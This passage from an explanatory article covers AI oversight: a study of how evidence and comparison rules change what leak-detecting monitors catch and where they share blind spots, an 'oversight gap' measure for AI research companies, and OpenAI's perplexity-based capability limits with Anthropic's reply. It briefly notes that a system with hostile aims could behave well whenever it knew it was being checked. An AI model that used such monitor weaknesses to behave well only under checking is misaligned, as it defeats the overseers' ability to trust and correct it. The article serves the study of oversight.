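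Xu then added one instruction telling seven of the monitors to check whether the answer was the right kind of value for the question. Their average score on obvious leaks rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, closing 61 per cent of the gap to the best possible score.

Leaks that look normal require more evidence. The monitor can repeat the request with a different customer's data on the server. If the answer changes, it must depend on the customer's data. The table shows the average scores for these leaks.

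| What the monitor had | Without a rule for comparing | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One exchange and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Under the rule, a monitor with only one exchange had to imagine a second run and compare the two. That didn't help, because the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2 per cent of the time. In the last row, all six models Xu tested got every case right once they had both the correct value and the rule.

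On these tasks, then, a fairly weak monitor can succeed if it has the right evidence and can use it properly, while a more capable one would still fail with the wrong evidence. This counts against the idea that an overseer's weakness explains all its failures, and it means that people can improve oversight without first building a stronger overseer.

But the study doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. A comparison of nine models can detect only a large effect, and Xu could not explain the remaining 16.2 points of the shortfall on obvious leaks. A stronger model might have worked out the missing instruction. The leaks were also accidental, whereas a system with hostile aims could behave well whenever it recognised that it was being checked.

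Someone also has to know which parts of the answer to compare. When a second detail in the answer could also leak, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7 per cent of leaks of that detail but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared the whole answer, they caught 90.4 per cent of the other leaks but also blocked 75.7 per cent of clean exchanges, because a chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice.

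Xu's own work shows how overseers can share a blind spot. In the first version of the test, two advanced language models certified that nobody could recognise any leak from a single exchange. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large numbers. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's earlier findings.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

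Neither a capability score nor a monitor's accuracy shows whether an organisation is checking enough of what its AI systems do. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed a measure of that for companies that use AI to do AI research:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Xu uses the same name for a different quantity, a monitor's shortfall. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. They distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, because a company with enough skilled staff and good tools may still skip the checks to save time or money.

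As the capability gap between AI agents and people widens, the oversight gap can widen or narrow. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes to its code each day, and 100 of them are important enough for a person to check. The staff check 80, so the oversight gap is 20. A year later, the agents are further ahead of the staff in ability and make 5,000 changes a day, of which 500 need checking. New tools allow the staff to check 300, almost four times as many as before, but the gap has grown to 200. If the better agents were also so reliable that only 250 changes needed checking, the staff could check them all and the gap would close.

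Chan and colleagues list ways AI could strengthen or weaken oversight. It could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, provide cheaper monitoring tools and leave detailed logs. But it could also produce results that people find hard to follow, and companies might employ fewer researchers. Those who remain could lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress would also raise the stakes of each decision, because a single new model could bring a larger jump in capability.

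They recommend tracking several indicators together, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and how many defects people missed at first and found later. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people and tools oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a figure from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. That figure bears on how much oversight Anthropic needs but doesn't measure how much it achieves.

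### Limiting capability until oversight catches up

Companies could also keep the gap from widening by holding back AI capability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

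If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the right ones probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The product of these is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, and the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each right token a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

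The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. This improvement compounds with each token, so for a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher (e²³).

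Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The yardstick measures only capability, but the rule makes further increases in capability depend on understanding and control. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the rule would hold down the need for oversight until companies achieved more oversight.

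In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one possible measure of progress. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objects to basing a limit on loss alone. His main objection is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so it misses everything the model gains at that stage. The Japanese site oaoage lists some of his examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores from Anthropic's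 internal capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable as measured by the index.

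Kaplan also argues that companies could change their loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Another, more practical problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

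Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of the OpenAI essays provides for outside checks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to such evaluators in September, naming METR as an example and comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's experience partly supports this criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. In November, however, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration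 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them.
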